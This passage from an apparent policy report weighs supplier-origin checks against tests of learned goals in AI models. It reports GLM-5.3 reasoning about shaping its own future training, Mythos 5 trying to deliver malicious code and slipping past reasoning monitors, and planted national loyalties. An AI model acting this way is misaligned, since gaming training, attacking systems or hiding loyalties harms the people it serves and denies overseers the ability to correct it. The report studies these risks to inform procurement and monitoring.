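The same questions about learned goals apply to Chinese models. Apollo Research, a safety lab, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that Z.ai's model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect later models.

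A model that understood how training works could act to protect an existing tendency. Its trainers might then see good scores and wrongly conclude that they had corrected the tendency. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

The finding does not depend on Chinese law or on Z.ai's loyalties, so it is not a reason to avoid Chinese models in particular. The Mythos 5 incidents show that switching to an American model does not remove the risk of bad learned goals, and an agency would have to examine the replacement just as carefully.

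### Checks on origin and checks on learned goals

Mythos 5 could have passed every check on its origin before the British test. A valid signature would have confirmed that Anthropic made the files. An ownership review would have found an American company, and a ban on Chinese models would not have applied. None of these checks involves running the model, so none could have revealed what it would do when it ran short of permitted options.

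| Check | What it can establish about origin and supplier | What it can establish about learned goals |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | Who released the files and whether anyone has changed them | Only that earlier test results apply to this copy |
| Ownership and legal review | Who could put pressure on the supplier | Almost nothing, unless someone planted the goal |
| Exclusion order | Nothing new, since it acts on what officials already believe | Nothing about the replacement |
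| Comparison with other models | Which model this one may descend from | Which faults it may have inherited |
| Training records | What data and base models the supplier used | What behavior the supplier rewarded |
| Realistic tests | Usually nothing | How the model acts, if it does not recognize the test |
| Study of internals | Possible signs of tampering | Possible signs that its stated reasons are not its real ones |
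| Records from use | Unannounced changes to a hosted model | What the model did in real work, once it has done it |

Evidence from a model's internals is still hard to interpret. Anthropic examined the values computed inside Mythos 5 during one of its own incidents and found only weak signs that the model was less sure of being in a simulation than it claimed. Researchers learned more from a simpler experiment, in which they showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding task. These copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real, which suggests that pursuing the task had affected the original's judgment.

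Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial tests, but reviews of them can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a January incident because it left out a set of runs. One type of automated monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's attack because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real system was involved. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that can block actions in real time reliably caught the behavior. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

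Detecting misconduct also depends on who holds the records. Anthropic could search its own test transcripts, but it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, so the Pentagon would have to notice any misconduct there.

### Planted loyalties and training choices

The two kinds of trust overlap when someone deliberately trains a goal into a model. Suppose a government orders a developer to train a model that favors that government's interests. This is a supply-chain attack, because the developer has corrupted the product before delivery. But the model has also learned a goal, which might affect its work in situations its trainers never considered. A model guarding a network might rank alerts about that country's hackers slightly lower than others, with no fixed trigger for a scanner to find.

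The hidden preference for Russia's interests in *AuditBench* was a mild form of such loyalty, and auditors often missed hidden behaviors of this kind. To investigate a real case, a government would need evidence about both the model's behavior and its origins. Tests might show which country a model favors, but it could have picked up the bias from ordinary text or censorship rules. Ownership records, insiders and training logs might show who had the motive and opportunity to instill the loyalty. Retraining might not remove it if the model protected goals it thought its developers wanted, but this is speculative, since GLM-5.3 reasoned about its training only occasionally.

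Honest suppliers also shape their models' goals. Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found no single cause. Adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct did reduce the bias on a separate test, so buyers have reason to ask suppliers how much of this training they do.

### Is a trustworthy supplier enough?

The argument for relying on the supplier is that outsiders know very little about a model, so they need an honest supplier to tell them about it. Anthropic's conduct after its incidents supports this. It searched its own records, told the affected organizations, published the transcript of the worst incident and agreed to give METR wide access. A dishonest company could have kept quiet, and customers might never have learned that Mythos 5 had this fault.

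But the disclosures came after the attacks, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The company acted in good faith but still misunderstood its own product. Its first public account, on July 30, described the incidents as closer to operational failures and apparently accepted the model's claim that it had believed its targets were simulated. By September the company had concluded that the reasoning was biased and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims.

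Even an honest supplier decides who can check its work. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic, for the first time, released a model without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's October results include Mythos 5.1, but they appeared after its release.

The difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is the clearest evidence against trusting a model because of its supplier. Both come from the same company and legal system, but in AISI's simulations one tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs and the other in 0.3 percent. Even if test awareness explains part of that gap, an approved-supplier list would treat the two models as equally safe, so approval has to apply to a particular version.

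### Can good behavior make up for a doubtful origin?

The opposite view is that a government should ignore where a model came from and judge it by what it does. This treats every supplier alike and would have caught problems that origin checks missed. Anthropic has run the same misconduct simulations on models from American developers and from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, so models can be tested this way regardless of the developer's nationality.

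Passing a test is much better evidence against an accidental fault than against a planted one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agency thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that a model has a serious fault. If the fault would be an accident, and the agency's tests would reveal it nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about one in 190. If a capable state would have designed the fault to survive testing, and the tests would reveal it only one time in ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to about one in 22. A model's origin therefore still matters after testing, because it affects how likely it is that someone built the model to pass.

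A model's origin also affects risks that no behavioral test measures, such as a host exposing an agency's code or withdrawing the model. The case for judging a model by its behavior is therefore strongest for an open-weight copy on an isolated machine, especially if the model only writes suggestions for people to check. For an agent that can change a live network, a government would want good evidence about both the supplier and the model, and should still limit the agent's permissions. In the British incident, a maintainer stopped the attack by refusing to approve the code.
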